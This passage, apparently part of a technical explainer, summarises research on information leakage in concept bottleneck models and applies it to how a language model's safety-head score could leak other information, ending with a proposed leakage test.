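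*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested the x-ray models with only one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independent training gave 0.58 to 0.79, as it should if the score contains only the concept. Joint training gave 0.44 to 0.50, so its scores must have contained information about the grade that the concept doesn't provide, which researchers call leakage.

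*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much information concept scores can leak. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept scores for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends entirely on the missing number, so the true concepts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. A concept score can encode the missing number's sign by being, say, 0.8 when that number is negative and 0.99 when it is positive. A person would read both scores as "positive", but the rest of the network can use the difference.

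*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer once the true ones are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the three-number task, the true concepts leave the answer a coin toss half the time, so H(y | c) is 0.5. If the scores settle the answer completely, the leakage is 0.5 bits.

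A weak concept loss makes leakage worse. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict whether at least one of two concepts was present. When the weight on the concept loss was λ = 0.01, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the final answer than like the concept.

Freezing doesn't remove leakage entirely. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's scores for "four" and "five". The true labels would have been useless for this, since every image was "not a four" and "not a five", but the second network was right 69% of the time. The scores reflect how closely an image resembles a four or a five, which gives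 some information about which digit it shows.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a bird classifier 22 concept scores and 500 extra numbers with no assigned meaning. He also added a loss that penalized wrong answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. The classifier named 73% of species correctly, compared with 48% for independent training, and its concept scores were about as accurate. Correcting its concepts still improved its answers. He accepts that leakage can be dangerous when inputs change or when a network learns a shortcut.

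His result suggests that the extra information does less harm if it can go somewhere besides the score. A safety head already allows this, since the model generates text from the whole hidden state, not from the score. The language-modelling loss is therefore less likely to push other information into the score than the species loss was in Koh and colleagues' networks. But it still trains the hidden state that the head reads, and nothing reserves the direction w for the safety property.

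A developer can test for leakage by adapting a measure from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the final answer. For a safety head, the developer would choose something the score shouldn't reveal, such as the topic of the conversation, and compare how well the true safety label and the head's score each predict it. Some gap between the two results is normal even on a frozen base, so the developer would measure how much it widens after joint training.
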